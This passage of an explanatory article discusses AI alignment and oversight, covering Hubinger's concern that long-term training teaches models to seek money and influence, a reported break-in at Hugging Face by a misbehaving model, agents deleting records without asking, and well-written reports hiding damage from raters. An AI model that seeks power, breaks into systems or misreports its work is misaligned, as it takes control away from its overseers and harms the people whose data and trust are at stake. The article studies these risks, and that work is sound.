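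Hubinger had been more worried two months earlier. He thought developers had met only "the easy version" of the problem, because misbehaving models stated their bad intentions in their written reasoning and staff could design situations that exposed them. His greatest concern was still training models on long-term goals in the real world, such as running a company. Money and influence help with almost any such goal, so this training could teach a model to seek them. He had earlier put the chance of a catastrophe from this kind of training at 20 to 25%.

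In November 2025 Hubinger wrote that developers had not yet done much of this training. They have since moved closer to it, and a single Kimi K3 practice run can include thousands of actions. But a long task in a simulated office is still much less demanding than running a real business for months. The Hugging Face break-in, which came after both essays, was plainly misbehaviour, so it fits Hubinger's description of the easy version. It also shows that developers had not yet solved even that version.

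Both men think people can still check what current models do, and want AI systems to help with the harder problem. Leike plans to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research, while people can still understand its work. Hubinger supports this plan, but thinks people must also study the hard parts now, because they may have to solve some of them before they can trust the model doing the research.

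According to *Alignment is not solved*, Claude already did most of the reading of records of other models' behaviour. This relieves the shortage of human time. One reader objected that closely related models may make the same mistakes, leaving no independent check, just as raters who share a bias can agree on the wrong answer.

### What people still judge

Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book now treats RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and verifiable rewards. RLHF is used mainly for style and other preferences that are hard to write down. For example, no program can check whether a reply to someone panicking about a presentation is suitably warm. Lambert says preference methods still work for training models to use tools but have become less popular, and the leading developers now concentrate on reinforcement learning in environments.

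An agent's task can call for both tests and human judgment. In the database example, tests can show whether the agent deleted any real customers' records, while people are better at judging whether its report is clear and whether it should have asked before deleting anything. If the tests are sound, raters can compare two short reports in five minutes without checking every command. But poor tests can miss damage that the raters can't see either, and the raters may then reward the agent for a well-written report.

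An AI judge can also make many of these comparisons, as it did for R1. But developers still need human choices to check the judge's choices against, and OpenAI was still paying contractors to rate conversations in 2026.

Some human judgement has moved from the comparisons into written principles. In 2022, OpenAI gave raters instructions on which answers to prefer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI says it published the document because people need a clear framework as AI systems become more capable and more widely used. Anthropic's constitution has a similar purpose for Claude.

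People also have to notice when the principles aren't working. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic's alignment training still relied heavily on staff reviewing what models did and adjusting the training. This takes far fewer people than collecting a million comparisons, but those people have to understand the agent's work.
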